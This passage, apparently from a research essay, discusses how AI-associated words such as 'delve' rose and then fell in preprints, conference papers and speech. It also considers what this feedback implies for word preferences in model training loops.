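| fostering | 1.4% | 3.2% | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| leverages | 0.6% | 2.0% | 5.4% | 8.7% |

Readers may have come to dislike words that they associate with AI. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) finds that "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in the abstracts of scientific preprints after March and April 2024, when researchers identified them as signs of AI use. Such a dislike would make ψ negative for a word that people recognise as a sign of AI, and it fits the dislike of "delve" in Juzek and Ward's first experiment.

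The models changed too. GPT-5 has a much weaker preference for "delve" than earlier versions, according to Yakura and colleagues. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of human–computer interaction conference papers, found that 11 of 17 words associated with AI had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, but 7 of those 11 had dropped below their earlier level by 2026. It attributes the peak to a single generation of models. Authors who copy a model's text will use "delve" less when the model does, even if they aren't trying to avoid the word.

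Speech helps distinguish the two explanations. If speakers had only stopped hearing "delve" from ChatGPT, their use of it should have returned to normal. It instead fell well below normal, which suggests that they were avoiding the word, although the estimated 35% drop is imprecise (95% interval 7% to 57%).

Exposure may therefore strengthen people's preference for a word until they notice the word, and weaken that preference afterwards. In a training loop, this could make a word more common at first and less common later. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) lists "delve", "realm" and "intricate" among the words that rose and then dropped, and plainer words such as "exhibit", "emphasize" and "establish" among those that surged. The plainer words may have lasted because readers don't notice them, or because developers had less reason to remove them. Neither these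 counts nor the experiments followed professional raters from one model to the next, so the size and even the sign of ψ in a real training loop remain unknown.
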